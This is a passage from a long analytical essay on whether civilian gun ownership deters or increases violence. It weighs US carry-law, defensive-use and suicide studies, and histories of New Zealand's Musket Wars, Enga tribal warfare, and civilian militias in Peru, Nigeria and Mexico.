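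Donohue, Cai and colleagues looked for such indirect effects in 65 cities with more than 250,000 people, using data from 1979 to 2019. After a right-to-carry law, violent crime rose by about 20 per cent and the value of stolen guns rose by 50 per cent. The share of violent crimes that police solved, usually with an arrest, fell by 9 per cent, which means they solved about 37 in every hundred instead of 40. In the smallest cities they studied, with 100,000 to 126,000 people, violent crime hardly changed.

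People who carry guns leave them in cars, where thieves find them. Donohue and colleagues cite a study of the county around Charlotte, North Carolina, in which permit holders were 268 per cent more likely to have a gun stolen than similar people without a permit. The police also have to deal with more gun thefts, accidental shots and permit checks, and may hesitate to approach people who could be armed. Arrests for minor offences fell by an estimated 17 per cent, which would fit more cautious policing, but the estimate is very uncertain.

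The causation could run the other way if more crime means more thefts of every kind and less police time for each case. Most of both effects remained when Donohue and colleagues adjusted for other stolen property and earlier violent crime. The estimated rise in gun theft shrank from 50 to about 36 per cent, and the drop in clearance from 9 to 8 per cent. They also found that violent crime rose most in the cities where gun theft rose most and clearance fell most, and they attribute at least 30 per cent of the rise in violence to these two changes. This last step is the weakest because it relies on a separate, imprecise estimate for each city. The theft figures also exclude New York and Chicago for lack of data.

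Lott and Moody reject both mechanisms in a 2024 paper, according to *Lott-Moody paper*, an account of it by the Buckeye Firearms Association, a gun-rights group. If they are right, the rise in violent crime has another cause or did not happen.

### How RAND rates the evidence

RAND (2026), an American research organisation, covered 207 studies of 18 kinds of gun law in the last scheduled edition of its review. *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) reports that RAND gives its highest rating, "supportive", to the evidence that shall-issue laws increase total homicides, gun homicides and violent crime. That rating requires at least three studies and two independent data sets, according to The Trace (2023), a news site that covers gun violence. RAND had called the evidence of harm "limited" in earlier editions and raised its rating in *Evidence About Effects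 of Gun Policies Grows and Supports Laws* (2023).

The rating reflects confidence that an effect exists, not how large it is. RAND is confident about homicide even though the synthetic-control study found no clear effect on murder. Murders are much rarer than assaults and robberies, so any one estimate is noisy, and other studies do find an increase. *Firearm Safety in a Country of Arms* cites work by Siegel and colleagues, who put the increase at about 9 per cent.

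In *Billionaire-funded 5th edition of RAND's gun policy report*, Williams objects that the review is paid for by Arnold Ventures, a foundation he regards as anti-gun. RAND names the foundation as the review's funder. The funding is a reason to read the ratings critically, but readers can compare them with the published studies.

The ratings are also less informative about current law than they seem. Many states now require no permit at all, and the Rockefeller Institute's *Guns in Public* notes that the few studies of these permitless laws have so far found no effect or mixed effects. Supporters of carrying also cite national crime figures. Alan Gottlieb of the Second Amendment Foundation, quoted in California Insider, links a record number of people carrying guns to record-low murder in 2025. But crime also depends on policing, prisons and much else, so a national fall in murder can't show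 what effect carrying had.

### How often people use guns in self-defence

Estimates of defensive gun use in the United States differ by more than a factor of ten. Kleck and Gertz telephoned about 5,000 adults for *Armed Resistance to Crime* (1995) and estimated roughly 2.5 million uses a year. The National Crime Victimization Survey, a large government survey, gives 61,000 to 65,000, according to research cited in *Lifetime and Past-Year Defensive Gun Use* (Anestis, Burke and colleagues, 2025).

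Kleck and Gertz asked all their respondents whether they had used a gun in self-defence, while the government survey asks only people who have reported a crime against them what they did to protect themselves. This difference matters a great deal when the event is rare, because even a few false reports can outnumber the true ones.

If 65,000 of 200 million adults really used a gun in self-defence last year, a survey of 5,000 adults would include one or two of them. The table gives the national estimate if some of the other respondents wrongly say they did too.

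| Others who wrongly say yes | Real cases in the survey | False cases in the survey | Estimated uses a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 0 | 65,000 |
| 0.1% | 1.6 | 5 | 265,000 |
| 0.5% | 1.6 | 25 | 1.1 million |
| 1% | 1.6 | 50 | 2.1 million |
| 1.25% | 1.6 | 62 | 2.6 million |

An error rate of just over one per cent is therefore enough to turn 65,000 into Kleck and Gertz's figure. False denials can't offset this, since only one or two people in the sample have a real case to hide.

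Respondents don't have to lie for this to happen. *Defensive gun use*, a study of news reports, mentions "telescoping", in which people remember an older event as if it fell within the past year, and a tendency to over-report rare events that make the teller look good. Some respondents also describe an act as self-defence when the other person would call it a threat. The study also points out that private surveys imply Americans shoot about 200,000 criminals a year in self-defence, twice the number of all gunshot deaths and injuries that hospitals and morgues see.

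Kleck and other defenders of the high figures reply that the government survey misses many cases. A person who carried a gun illegally has good reason not to tell a federal interviewer, and someone who scared off a prowler may not think of it as a crime to report. Both points are reasonable, and the true number is probably above 65,000. But they don't justify a figure in the millions, because they don't explain what happened to all the criminals who would have been wounded.

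In 2024, Anestis and colleagues surveyed 3,000 adults with access to a gun. About 92 per cent had never used one in self-defence. For each type of defensive use the survey asked about, such as showing a gun to someone who threatened them, fewer than one per cent had done it in the past year. But even a small share can scale up to a large national total. Twenty people said they had shown a gun in the past year. If roughly 100 million American adults have access to one, that implies about 670,000 incidents, ten times the government survey's figure. Because this estimate is based on only 20 people, it would change a lot if a few of them had misremembered when the incident happened.

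None of these counts measures deterrence. If burglars avoid a street because its residents own guns, the residents don't need to use them. Defensive uses could therefore be rare even if deterrence is strong, so the studies of crime rates carry more weight.

### Guns at home

*Gun Ownership as a Risk Factor for Homicide in the Home* (Kellermann et al., 1993) compared homes where someone had been murdered with similar homes in the same neighbourhoods. The odds of a homicide were 2.7 times as high in homes with a gun, after adjustment for factors such as illegal drug use and earlier violence in the household. Critics replied that people buy guns because they are in danger, and that some killers brought their own weapon. The study could adjust only for the dangers it measured, so its figure probably overstates the effect of the gun itself.

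The evidence on suicide is better. *Handgun Ownership and Suicide in California* (Studdert et al., 2020) followed some 26 million people for up to 12 years. Men who owned handguns were about eight times as likely as other men to kill themselves with a gun, and women who owned handguns were about 35 times as likely as other women. Some owners bought a gun for that purpose, since the risk was highest just after purchase. But owners didn't kill themselves more often by other means, as they should have if the whole difference came from their being more suicidal to begin with.

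Studdert and colleagues analysed men and women separately. This matters because a comparison that ignored sex would mix up the effect of owning a gun with the effect of being a man. In figures from the same Californian project, reported in *Updated Estimate of the Number of Extreme Risk Protection Orders*, men made up 84 per cent of the handgun owners who died by suicide and 69 per cent of the non-owners who did.

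State data also link guns to suicide. RAND reports that household gun ownership is associated with 60 per cent of the variation in suicide rates between states, more than any other factor it examined. Other factors matter too, since Alaska and Colorado have considerably higher suicide rates than states with similar gun ownership. Any estimate of how a gun affects a typical household's safety has to include suicide, which accounts for more than half of American gun deaths and which deterring criminals does not prevent.

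### Brazil and Ecuador

Brazil restricted guns in 2003 and later loosened the rules. Its Disarmament Statute barred most civilians from carrying guns and made them harder to buy, and the government bought back several hundred thousand. Gun deaths fell in 2004 after rising for more than a decade. *Menos Armas, Menos Crimes* (Cerqueira and de Mello, 2012) compared towns in São Paulo state and estimated that one per cent fewer guns meant up to two per cent fewer homicides. If gun ownership deters crime, robbery and theft should rise when citizens disarm, but the study found no such rise. However, São Paulo's homicide rate was already falling steeply for other reasons, and killings in Brazil as a whole reached a record by 2017 with the statute still in force.

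From 2019, President Jair Bolsonaro loosened Brazil's gun rules by decree, and the number of licensed sport shooters, hunters and collectors multiplied. Homicides were lower at the end of his term than before it, and his supporters credit armed citizens. Critics answer that the fall began in 2018, before he took office, as a war between the country's two largest gangs died down. Homicides also kept falling after President Lula tightened the rules again in 2023. The national totals are therefore weak evidence for either side.

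In April 2023, Ecuador's president, Guillermo Lasso, allowed civilians to carry guns for self-defence, after gangs fighting over cocaine routes had nearly doubled the country's homicide rate in a year. The rate rose from about 26 per 100,000 people in 2022 to about 45 in 2023, fell somewhat in 2024 and reached a new high in 2025. The change clearly didn't stop the violence, but it would also be wrong to blame it for the rise, which was already well under way and came mainly from gangs that carried guns without permits.

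### Private benefits and costs to others

A shopkeeper on a violent street may be safer with a gun even if carry laws make his state more violent, because an effect averaged over millions of people is weak evidence about his case. People in real danger seem to account for much of the serious defensive gun use. In the survey by Anestis and colleagues, 22 of the 37 people who had ever fired at someone threatening them had also been shot at some point, compared with about two per cent of the whole sample. Their guns may have saved them, or may have been part of a way of life that got them shot, and the survey data can't distinguish between these explanations.

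Other people bear many of the consequences when someone owns or carries a gun. If criminals avoid everyone because some victims are armed, a carrier's neighbours are protected too, and economists would say that too few people carry. They would say that too many do if carrying endangers the neighbours, because robbers arm themselves in response and thieves take guns from cars. The robbery figures suggest that the harm to others outweighs the benefit, at least in big American cities. In a later study, Studdert and colleagues found that adults without handguns who lived with a handgun owner were more than twice as likely to die by homicide as those who lived with non-owners. They were also much more likely to be shot dead at home by a partner.

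Gun owners have little reason to take such harms into account. Donohue, Aneja and Weber estimate that carrying guns outside the home leads to about 100,000 gun thefts a year among 16 million permit holders, or one for every 160. An owner therefore faces a small chance of losing a few hundred dollars, while the greater harm falls on the people who encounter the thief.

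## Histories of rival communities that all acquired guns

In New Zealand in the early nineteenth century, and in Enga, a highland province of Papua New Guinea, since 1990, neighbouring communities acquired guns while government was weak or absent. American permit holders, by contrast, live under police and courts, and most studies of a sudden gun supply stop before rivals have had time to catch up. In both New Zealand and Enga, killing rose sharply and later fell. Some historians say it fell in New Zealand because everyone finally had guns.

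### Ngāpuhi's head start

The Māori tribes of New Zealand fought each other long before European traders brought muskets. According to NZHistory, a government history website, these earlier wars were fought hand-to-hand, were often ritualised, and killed relatively few people.

The first attempt to win with muskets failed. In about 1807, some 500 warriors of Ngāpuhi, a northern tribe, marched against two rival tribes with a handful of guns. According to RNZ's *The Musket Wars*, the rivals attacked first, while Ngāpuhi were settling down to eat. When Ngāpuhi raised their muskets, the commander of Ngāti Whātua, one of the rival tribes, told his men to drop to the ground. They then closed in before Ngāpuhi could reload.

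A few muskets were not much use to a war party. Bentley (1997), in *Tribal Guns, Tribal Gunners*, explains that even a British army musket misfired once in every seven to ten shots and was inaccurate beyond about 50 yards. Most of the guns Māori bought at first were worse, because traders wanted customers to come back for replacements.

Hongi Hika, a Ngāpuhi leader who had hidden in a swamp during the 1807 defeat, concluded that his tribe needed many more guns. European ships visited the tribe's harbour, the Bay of Islands, more than any other in New Zealand. *Firearms on the fringe of empire* (Hepburn-Roper, 2022) finds that this gave Ngāpuhi a near monopoly on the early gun trade. From 1818 they raided across the North Island. Their war parties still carried few guns (one party of 800 had 35) and relied on the noise to terrify people who had never faced gunfire. In 1821 Hongi returned from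 England and Sydney with about 300 muskets. That September a missionary watched about 2,000 Ngāpuhi warriors set out with 1,000 guns.

By the end of 1823 Hongi's armies had stormed four major strongholds. Bentley's death tolls come largely from missionaries and nineteenth-century historians. The historian Angela Ballara thinks such writers exaggerated, according to a review of her book *Taua* in *New Zealand Books*.

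| Year | Stronghold | Defenders killed (Bentley) | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1821 | Mauinaina, in what is now Auckland | About 1,000 | Ngāpuhi lost about 100 |
| 1821 | Te Tōtara, near Thames | More than 1,000 | Ballara puts the deaths at 60 |
| 1822 | Mātakitaki, in Waikato | About 1,500 | Many died in a stampede |
| 1823 | Mokoia Island, Rotorua | About 1,000 | Ngāpuhi lost about 300 |

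At Mātakitaki the unfamiliar sound of the guns caused a panic, and a bridge collapsed under the people trying to escape. Some of the early advantage therefore came from the novelty of muskets, which could not last. Ngāpuhi also suffered heavy casualties as attackers. One estimate that Bentley cites puts them at 19 per cent of the tribe's warriors over the whole period.

### The race to catch up

Any tribe within reach of Ngāpuhi now had to get muskets or risk having to flee. RNZ reports that traders asked up to 200 baskets of potatoes or 25 pigs for one gun. Many also took flax, a plant fibre for making rope. Bentley quotes a calculation from the time that a musket cost half a ton of flax and its ammunition another half ton. To arm 100 fighting men, a group therefore had to scrape 100 tons of flax by hand, as fast as it could.

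Captives did much of the work that paid for guns. Te Ara's *The musket-wars period* explains that custom required men to grow the sweet potato, the older staple, but women and slaves could grow the European potato. This left men more time to fight, and war parties could carry potatoes on long campaigns. Communities traded food for guns and used the guns to take more captives, who grew more food. Some traders gave a musket for two preserved human heads, and captors killed hundreds of people to supply that trade.

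Tribes did not all reach parity in guns at once. Several attacked others that were further behind, so some tribes were still losing people for lack of guns while others were catching up. Keane's *Musket wars* describes these attacks. The Waikato tribes, which lost so many people at Mātakitaki, invaded Taranaki in 1826 and attacked it again in the early 1830s. They had earlier expelled Ngāti Toa, who moved south and from 1827 attacked tribes in the South Island. In 1835 two allies of Ngāti Toa invaded the Chatham Islands, far to the east, and conquered the Moriori, who were pacifists.

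By the 1830s most tribes were heavily armed. Hepburn-Roper found in shipping records that traders exported more than 18,000 muskets to New Zealand in that decade. That is about one for every five or six people in a population of perhaps 100,000, although many of the muskets must have replaced broken ones. Traders were also willing to arm both sides. When Ngāpuhi besieged a fort at Tauranga in 1832, one trader supplied the besiegers and several others supplied the defenders.

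### Muskets against earth walls

Māori also redesigned their forts. They dug deep trenches, built raised firing positions and put up earth walls thick enough to stop musket balls. A strong position could make up for a shortage of guns. According to Bentley, about 150 people with a single musket drove off six assaults by 800 Waikato warriors at Te Namu in Taranaki in 1833. Their chief fired the musket from a platform.

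When both sides had guns and good walls, battles dragged on and settled little. A trader told a British parliamentary committee that some 3,000 people took part in a war in the Bay of Islands in 1837. He said they fired at least 20,000 rounds on each day of fighting, and hardly anyone died. A missionary reported that by 1831 Ngāi Te Rangi, the tribe that held the fort at Tauranga, had ten muskets for each man. He knew of no attack they had made on another tribe since getting the guns.

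That is about as close as the history of small arms comes to the hopeful case for equal access. But surprise attacks still succeeded in the 1830s. Bentley notes that victories in those years came from ambushes and sudden attacks, not from large numbers or heavy gunfire.

### How many people died

Te Ara, New Zealand's national encyclopedia, gives a likely figure of around 20,000 deaths from direct and indirect causes, though it notes that the true number is unknown. That would be one person in five, or about half a per cent of the population a year from 1807 to 1845. The figure includes deaths from European diseases, which war parties and refugees probably helped to spread.

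Early writers claimed 60,000 to 80,000 deaths between 1820 and 1840, which Ballara considers too high. Besides cutting the toll at Te Tōtara, she lowers the one at Kaiapoi, in the South Island, from more than 1,400 to between 300 and 500. Missionaries had a motive to exaggerate, since horror stories helped them win support. If the tolls reported for other famous battles are as inflated, far fewer than 20,000 people died in the fighting itself.

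The death toll also leaves out much of the harm. RNZ cites an estimate that the wars killed, injured, enslaved or drove from their land about 50,000 people, half of all Māori. Ballara suspects this figure is exaggerated too, because tribes often left an area during a war and came back in large numbers afterwards.

### Did parity end the Musket Wars?

The historian James Belich, quoted by RNZ, argued that unequal access to muskets and potatoes set off the wars, and that the fighting ended once every tribe had both. The timing of Ngāpuhi's victories supports him. They won their great victories while most of their targets had few guns, and won little after those targets armed themselves. In 1828 Waikato began raiding northwards.

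Other changes in the same years could each have reduced the fighting, even if half the tribes had still been without muskets. Campaigning wore out tribal economies, and European diseases spread. Hongi died in 1828, and no later Ngāpuhi leader could make so many groups join a campaign. Christianity gained followers, some of whom gave up revenge on principle.

However, the stalemate may have partly caused the exhaustion and the spread of Christianity. NZHistory's *End of the wars* reports that chiefs had long ignored the missionaries, who gained influence when quick victories no longer seemed possible and rivals wanted a way to make peace without losing face. The invasion of the Chatham Islands also suggests that parity in weapons helped bring peace. In 1835, when war-weariness and the missions were supposedly calming the country, two tribes were still willing to conquer people who would not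 fight back.

Ballara doubts that muskets drove the wars. According to NZHistory's *The Musket Wars*, war was the accepted last resort in Māori disputes, and in her view the tribes would have fought even without muskets or Europeans. Paul D'Arcy, a historian of the Pacific, points to cases across the region where fighters learned to rush musketeers who were reloading, as Ngāti Whātua had done in 1807. If he is right, having more muskets was a smaller advantage than the stories about Hongi's armies suggest, and losing that advantage explains less of the peace.

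These doubts are more persuasive about why the tribes fought than about how many people died. Ballara accepts that muskets made the wars deadlier, though by less than earlier writers assumed. Research on modern civil wars similarly links small arms imports to more deaths but not to more wars. Rawiri Taonui, who reviewed her book, objects that she may underrate the musket where only one side had it. The prices Māori paid for muskets suggest they thought the weapon mattered a great deal.

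Ballara and Belich both give potatoes a large role in the wars because potatoes fed the long campaigns. But the spread of potatoes can't explain why attacks stopped being worthwhile, since well-fed people armed only with clubs were still vulnerable to muskets. If parity helped end the wars, it was parity in muskets and forts.

### Guns arrive in Enga

The Enga kept guns out of their wars for as long as they could. Their clans had 350 to 1,000 people each and had fought for centuries over insults, injuries and the balance of power between neighbours. From about 1850 they made peace by paying compensation in pigs and other valuables. The anthropologist Polly Wiessner argued in *From Spears to M-16s* that such wars are mostly retaliation, which restores a balance so that neighbours can trade again. Wars became common again in the 1970s, as Australian rule was ending, but the clans fought with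 bows and arrows. In the 1980s Wiessner used to watch the fighting from a hill while she ate lunch.

In 1990 Enga men aged about 17 to 28 took shotguns and M-16 assault rifles into battle. *Toward peace* (Wiessner and Pupu, 2012) describes the roughly 15 years of devastation that followed. According to *How tribal courts can end war* (2012), a University of Utah account of this research, most Enga had rejected guns to avoid carnage, but a few hot-headed youths started an arms race. An agreement not to use a weapon is fragile if any small group can break it.

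The rifles came from businessmen, politicians, the police and the army. Ambushes and raids replaced pitched battles, and clans hired skilled gunmen, whom people called "Rambos". The guns also changed who held power inside each clan, and the people who knew how to stop a war lost the authority to do it. One elder told Wiessner that when he tried to settle a conflict in the old way, young men with rifles told him his day was over.

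Between 1991 and 2010 about 500 wars killed 4,816 people, roughly one per cent of the population.

| Period | Average deaths per war |
|---|---|
| Before colonial rule | 3.7 |
| 1991–95 | 19 |
| 1996–2000 | 17 |
| 2001–05 | 10 |
| 2006–10 | 5 |

The first figure must come from oral history, since outsiders had little contact with the Enga before the 1950s. People probably remember large wars better than small ones, so the true average may have been even lower and the rise after 1990 even steeper. Similarly, if Wiessner and Pupu heard about more of the small wars in recent years, the average would fall even if large wars were as common as before. But that is unlikely to explain the whole change. Wars with 51 to 300 deaths fell from 9 per cent of all wars in 1991–95 to 1 per cent in 2006–10, while those with one to five deaths rose from 23 to 74 per cent.

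Clans first began to stop their wars sooner, and wars became less deadly well before they became less frequent. If each of the four periods after 1990 had had the same number of wars, the overall average would be nearly 13 deaths per war. The actual average is 9.6, so more of the wars must have come in the later, less deadly periods. The University of Utah account also reports that the number of wars rose until about 2009. Clans whose enemies had rifles therefore kept starting wars for almost two decades, which is hard to reconcile with strong deterrence.

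### How the village courts worked

Papua New Guinea set up village courts in 1974, separate from its formal courts. The magistrates were local leaders with little legal training, and the government told them to apply custom. In 1982 it added a branch for settling tribal wars. The branch's magistrates try to step in early, sending some of the fighters home to "drink Coca Cola" and make peace, which updates an older custom of chewing sugar cane. Then they negotiate compensation, usually in pigs, which the offender's clan hands over at a public ceremony. The payment shows that the clan accepts responsibility, and it gives the victim's relatives an alternative to revenge.

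Only 10 per cent of cases in the state's district courts ended in a fine or jail, because witnesses failed to appear or the parties took the case elsewhere. In the intertribal courts, 98 per cent ended in compensation or an agreement to negotiate it. This comparison overstates the advantage of the intertribal courts, since people who go to a mediator have often already decided to settle.

The courts cannot be the whole explanation, because the branch for tribal wars had existed for eight years when the guns arrived, and it failed to stop the killing. Wiessner says economic exhaustion came first. War had driven people off their land, and they saw that it gained them nothing. They then turned to the courts and used Christianity to justify the peace. By then the courts were also quicker. Live Science's *Old Traditions Ease Tribes' Modern Warfare* reports that magistrates had acquired mobile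 phones and better vehicles.

### The killing returns

"There are almost no wars now," Wiessner told Live Science in 2012. She and Pupu warned that the growing number of discontented young men and disputes over natural resources could start a new cycle of war. They expected compensation to work less well as clans grew, because people are less willing to give up pigs for a relative they barely know.

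Violence later returned to Enga, which had 79 violent incidents between 2018 and 2022, the most in the highlands, according to research cited in RNZ's *Leaders of PNG province plagued by violence vow to weed out illegal guns* (2026). In February 2024 a massacre in one Enga village killed at least 49 people, though police at first reported 64 bodies. The province's governor, Peter Ipatas, says, as the elders did in the 1990s, that tribes used to discuss whether to fight, while now young men start fights without asking anyone.

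Fighting broke out again in Wapenamanda district about a year after a peace agreement in July 2024. In *Slow peacebuilding to prevent the outbreak of fighting following peace*, Kipongi, Forsyth and Dinnen (2025) argue that both sides will test an agreement with small breaches, and that the peace can break down unless a trusted local monitor responds quickly. Respected mediators and village magistrates could do this work but had no steady funding, even for transport and phones.

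*Women trafficked, kids taught to shoot in PNG's tribal warfare industry* (Faa and Gunga 2026) reports that by March 2026 leaders of one alliance in Enga estimated they had lost about 800 people in seven years. If that is right, the alliance was losing more than 110 people a year, while the whole province lost about 240 a year between 1991 and 2010. The estimate comes from a party to the war, so it may be too high. A former warlord told the reporters that boys of seven or eight go into battle, and a hired gunman confirmed that clans give him women as payment. The report describes hiring gunmen as new to the area, though clans elsewhere in Enga had hired "Rambos" in the 1990s.

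Guns are plentiful in Enga, but access to them is unequal. A draft UN-funded study estimates that people in the highlands hold about 100,000 illegal weapons. But military rifles cost thousands of dollars, and villagers told the study's researchers that politicians and businessmen pay for them. Kipongi and colleagues say only a handful of people in each community use the guns. Most families depend on these men for protection and have little control over them.

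The warlords whom Faa and Gunga met had made peace and agreed to hand in their weapons, and the government was planning a national gun amnesty. Police were also using force, and one raid in January 2026 killed five people. Earlier buyback schemes in Enga failed. Kipongi and colleagues think a new one can work only if people feel safe without guns.

### The cost of reaching parity

The worst period lasted about 15 years in both places, starting in 1818 in New Zealand and in 1990 in Enga. The yearly death toll was roughly 0.5 per cent of the population in New Zealand and 0.05 per cent in Enga, about a tenfold difference. The true gap is smaller, because the New Zealand estimate includes disease and other indirect deaths, while Enga's includes only people who died in wars.

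In New Zealand the heaviest losses fell on tribes that got muskets late or never. The stalemate of the 1830s may have been a benefit of equal access, but it came too late for the people who had already died, been enslaved or lost their land. Bentley argues that the wars also emptied large areas and so opened the way for European settlers, who met little armed resistance until the 1860s. Arming everyone at once would avoid the delay, but when Albania came close to doing that in 1997, its homicides rose sixfold.

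Parity did not bring peace to Enga by itself. The difference from New Zealand may lie partly in the weapons. Muskets were slow to load, and an earth wall could stop the ball. An M-16 in an ambush is closer to the moderately destructive weapons in the model described earlier, which do the most harm to a victim taken by surprise. Exhaustion and Christianity accompanied the decline in fighting in both places, so they may explain more of New Zealand's peace than Belich's formula implies.

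Two cases cannot show how often parity in guns deters violence. Historians and reporters pay attention to New Zealand and Enga because so many people died there, while communities that bought guns and stayed peaceful are easy to overlook. Other armed rivals, such as the cattle herders of Karamoja in Uganda, need separate study.

The decline in Enga lasted only about a decade, although people there kept their guns. Peace between the tribes of New Zealand held better, but Britain took over the country in 1840, only a few years after the stalemate began. In 1845, a war party from one tribe was going to attack a fort in Taranaki when a bishop and a British army major talked both sides out of fighting. Because British officials were already intervening, nobody can tell how long the peace would have lasted if it had depended only on both sides having muskets.

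## Field studies of civilian militias, weak states and disarmament

The tribes of New Zealand and the clans of Enga bought their own guns and chose whom to fight. In many civil wars, governments instead arm villagers to keep rebels out of places the army can't hold. These villagers mostly stay at home and defend their own land, so their experience is a good test of whether armed people can protect themselves. Governments have also disarmed one community while its neighbours kept their guns, which shows what happens when access stops being equal.

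### Village defence in civil wars

Clayton and Thomson (2016), in *Civilianizing Civil Conflict*, define a civilian defence force as a pro-government militia of ordinary civilians who live at home and defend only their own area against rebels. Of 331 pro-government militias active between 1981 and 2007, 50 fit this definition, including Peru's peasant patrols and Turkey's village guards. They compared years of civil war with and without such a force, controlling for factors such as income, terrain, type of government and rebel strength. The last column of the table follows from the standard errors in their main models.

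| Predicted deaths in a year | Without a force | With a force | 95% range for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed by the government | 66 | 22 | 27 to 86% lower |
| Civilians killed by a rebel group | 63 | 153 | 1.4 to 4.6 times as many |
| Battle deaths | 220 | 751 | 2.2 to 5.3 times as many |

They attribute the results to local knowledge. Soldiers who can't tell guerrillas from farmers often do nothing or attack whole villages. Villagers know who the rebels are, so with their help the army can choose its targets and kills fewer bystanders. The rebels then lose their hiding places and start treating the village as an enemy. They kill civilians to punish those who changed sides and to scare others out of doing the same.

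In a war with one rebel group, the predicted number of civilians killed by both sides together rises from 129 to 175, but the ranges are wide enough that the true total could have fallen. Both figures are for governments and rebels that had already killed civilians the year before, so they apply only to brutal wars.

The larger problem is that the study mostly compares different wars. In 85 per cent of the conflicts in the rebel data, a civilian defence force was either always or never present, so there was little change over time to study. Governments may organise villagers where rebels are already massacring them, which would make the militias look more harmful than they are. This is less likely to explain the fall in government killings, because governments probably also kill more civilians in the worst wars, so that half of the result is more credible.

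Civilian defence forces seem to help governments win. Peic (2014), in *Civilian Defense Forces, State Capacity, and Government Victory in Counterinsurgency Wars*, studied insurgencies from 1944 to 2006 and found that a government was 53 per cent more likely to defeat guerrillas if it used such forces. A government that would otherwise win four wars in ten would therefore win about six. Winning sooner could save lives overall, but only if the war were much shorter. At Clayton and Thomson's predicted rates, a ten-year war without a militia kills 2,200 people in battle, and a war with one reaches that total in just under three years.

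According to Peic, these forces help the government partly by provoking rebels into reprisals against civilians, which turn the population against the rebels. A militia can therefore help the government while bringing severe harm to the village that supplied it.

### Peru's peasant patrols

Peru is probably the best case for arming villagers. The Maoist guerrillas of Shining Path began their war there in 1980, mostly in the poor highlands of Ayacucho. Resistance was very dangerous at first. In April 1983, after villagers killed a local commander, guerrillas killed 69 people, including children, in and around the town of Lucanamarca. The villagers' early patrols had spears, slings and homemade guns. In the early 1990s the government legalised the patrols and gave them thousands of shotguns, and Shining Path lost much of its hold on the countryside.

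Zech concludes in *Between Two Fires* that these self-defence forces played a crucial role in defeating the insurgency. It also helped that police captured Shining Path's leader, Abimael Guzmán, in September 1992 and that the army had become somewhat more selective by then. But the patrols kept guerrillas out of villages in places where the army had failed to for years, which made it hard for the guerrillas to get food or recruits.

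*The Recognition of Indigenous Peruvian Communities and Declining Violence*, from Stanford's CDDRL, describes the political scientist Michael Albertus's research on indigenous communities that the Peruvian state had legally recognised. More people in these communities joined self-defence committees, and soldiers and other civilians committed less violence there. Violence by Shining Path hardly changed at first, perhaps because the guerrillas targeted these communities, and fell only later. This order fits Clayton and Thomson's results. However, recognition also affected land disputes and ties to the state, so the committees don't account for the whole decline.

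Violence also helps to create such groups. According to Kohler's (2015) *Laudatio*, a citation for a Swiss dissertation prize, Livia Schubiger's doctoral thesis found that local people organise and arm themselves when a state attacks civilians indiscriminately. She also found that such attacks can suppress a conflict for a while but are counterproductive in the longer run. Here too, people arm themselves out of fear, so simple counts can't show whether the patrols saved lives.

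### Who controls the militia

Armed villagers can also become a danger to their own village. Colombia's paramilitaries began partly as local defence groups against guerrillas and went on to commit most of the massacres in the country's civil war. Agbiboa describes the same danger in north-eastern Nigeria, where the Civilian Joint Task Force militia fights Boko Haram jihadists. Working with such groups can reduce the army's violence against civilians, but insurgents take revenge on the population, and the militias may "turn bad".

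Buba et al. used field research in Nigeria to find out why some militias protected people much better than others. Communities with trusted leaders and people who worked well together set up their own militias, kept control of the members and were safer from Boko Haram. Communities without these strengths often got a militia that the army had organised. They struggled to control it, and it was ineffective against the rebels. Both kinds of community had armed men, so the difference came from organisation. Strong communities may also be safer for other reasons, so it is hard to say how much of the protection came from the guns.

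### Mexico's self-defence groups

The Knights Templar, a drug cartel, took over most of the Mexican state of Michoacán in 2011 and promised to protect people from extortion and outside gangs. It then extorted money from nearly every kind of business. In February 2013 a couple of hundred armed men rose against it, calling themselves *autodefensas*, or self-defence groups. *Ten Years of Vigilantes* (Le Cour Grandmaison, 2023) describes what followed, based on fieldwork and more than 70 interviews. The groups grew to about 15,000 men, controlled 34 of the state's 112 municipalities at their peak, and had broken the cartel by August 2015.

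That is about as clear a victory as armed citizens have won against organised crime. The federal government had kept thousands of troops in Michoacán since 2006 without achieving this. But the groups had federal support, which they had asked for. After some early repression, the government shared intelligence with them, ran joint patrols and enrolled some of the men in a new rural police force.

The peace didn't last. Leaders who had gained territory during the uprising used it to control local trade, legal and illegal. Some former self-defence groups joined local criminals in an alliance called the United Cartels, which fought the Jalisco New Generation Cartel from 2019 to 2022. An activist told Le Cour Grandmaison that the self-defence groups had left behind "fiefdoms" whose leaders made deals, broke them and went back to killing each other. Between 2015 and 2021, homicides rose by 187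 per cent in Michoacán and by roughly 70 per cent in Mexico as a whole, so a national trend explains part of the state's increase. In 2022, Michoacán's homicide rate was 51 per 100,000 people.

Neighbouring Guerrero also had self-defence groups, but fewer deaths. *Organizational Form and Fragmentation in the Lethal Outcomes of Mexico's Vigilante Mobilizations* attributes this partly to who ran them. Communities sponsored the groups in Guerrero, whose leaders saw the struggle as defensive. The groups in Michoacán were led and funded by businessmen who saw it as offensive. Splits within the movement also led to killings. This resembles the Nigerian finding. Another reason for the difference may be that the Knights Templar were a harder enemy than the gangs in Guerrero.

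Business funding doesn't always turn a militia into a gang. In Tancítaro, at the centre of Michoacán's avocado region, a self-defence group partly funded by exporters was still active ten years after the uprising. As avocado exports grew in the 2010s, cartel-related homicides in avocado-growing areas fell compared with other violent parts of Mexico. Armed guards may have kept the cartels out, but a booming crop also gives young men better work than crime.

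Two other studies explain where the Mexican groups formed. Phillips (2016), in *Inequality and the Emergence of Vigilante Organizations*, argues that they emerge in unequal places, where poorer people feel less secure than their wealthy neighbours. Osorio, Schubiger and Weintraub (2020), in *Legacies of Resistance*, studied the link to the Cristero rebellion of the 1920s, in which Catholic villagers took up arms against an anti-clerical government. They used newspaper reports to find which of 2,456 municipalities had self-defence groups in 2013, and old military maps to find where Cristero brigades had fought. About 9 per cent of municipalities had a group. Those where the brigades had fought were 6.6 percentage points more likely to have one, after adjustment for geography and earlier history.

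Something else about those places could explain both uprisings, so Osorio and colleagues also used towns' proximity to the three of Mexico's 38 bishops who openly supported the rebellion. Towns near one of these bishops were more likely to join it, for reasons presumably unrelated to drug cartels. With this method the effect was 36 points, or 19 after accounting for the groups' geographic clustering. The estimates differ too much to say how large the effect is, but they are all in the same direction.

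Neither study measures whether the groups made anyone safer, but both are relevant to judging that. If villages with old networks of trust are the ones that arm, they might have resisted the cartels better than other villages even without rifles. Comparing armed and unarmed villages would then overstate how much the guns helped, because some of the difference would come from trust.

### Somalia and Somaliland

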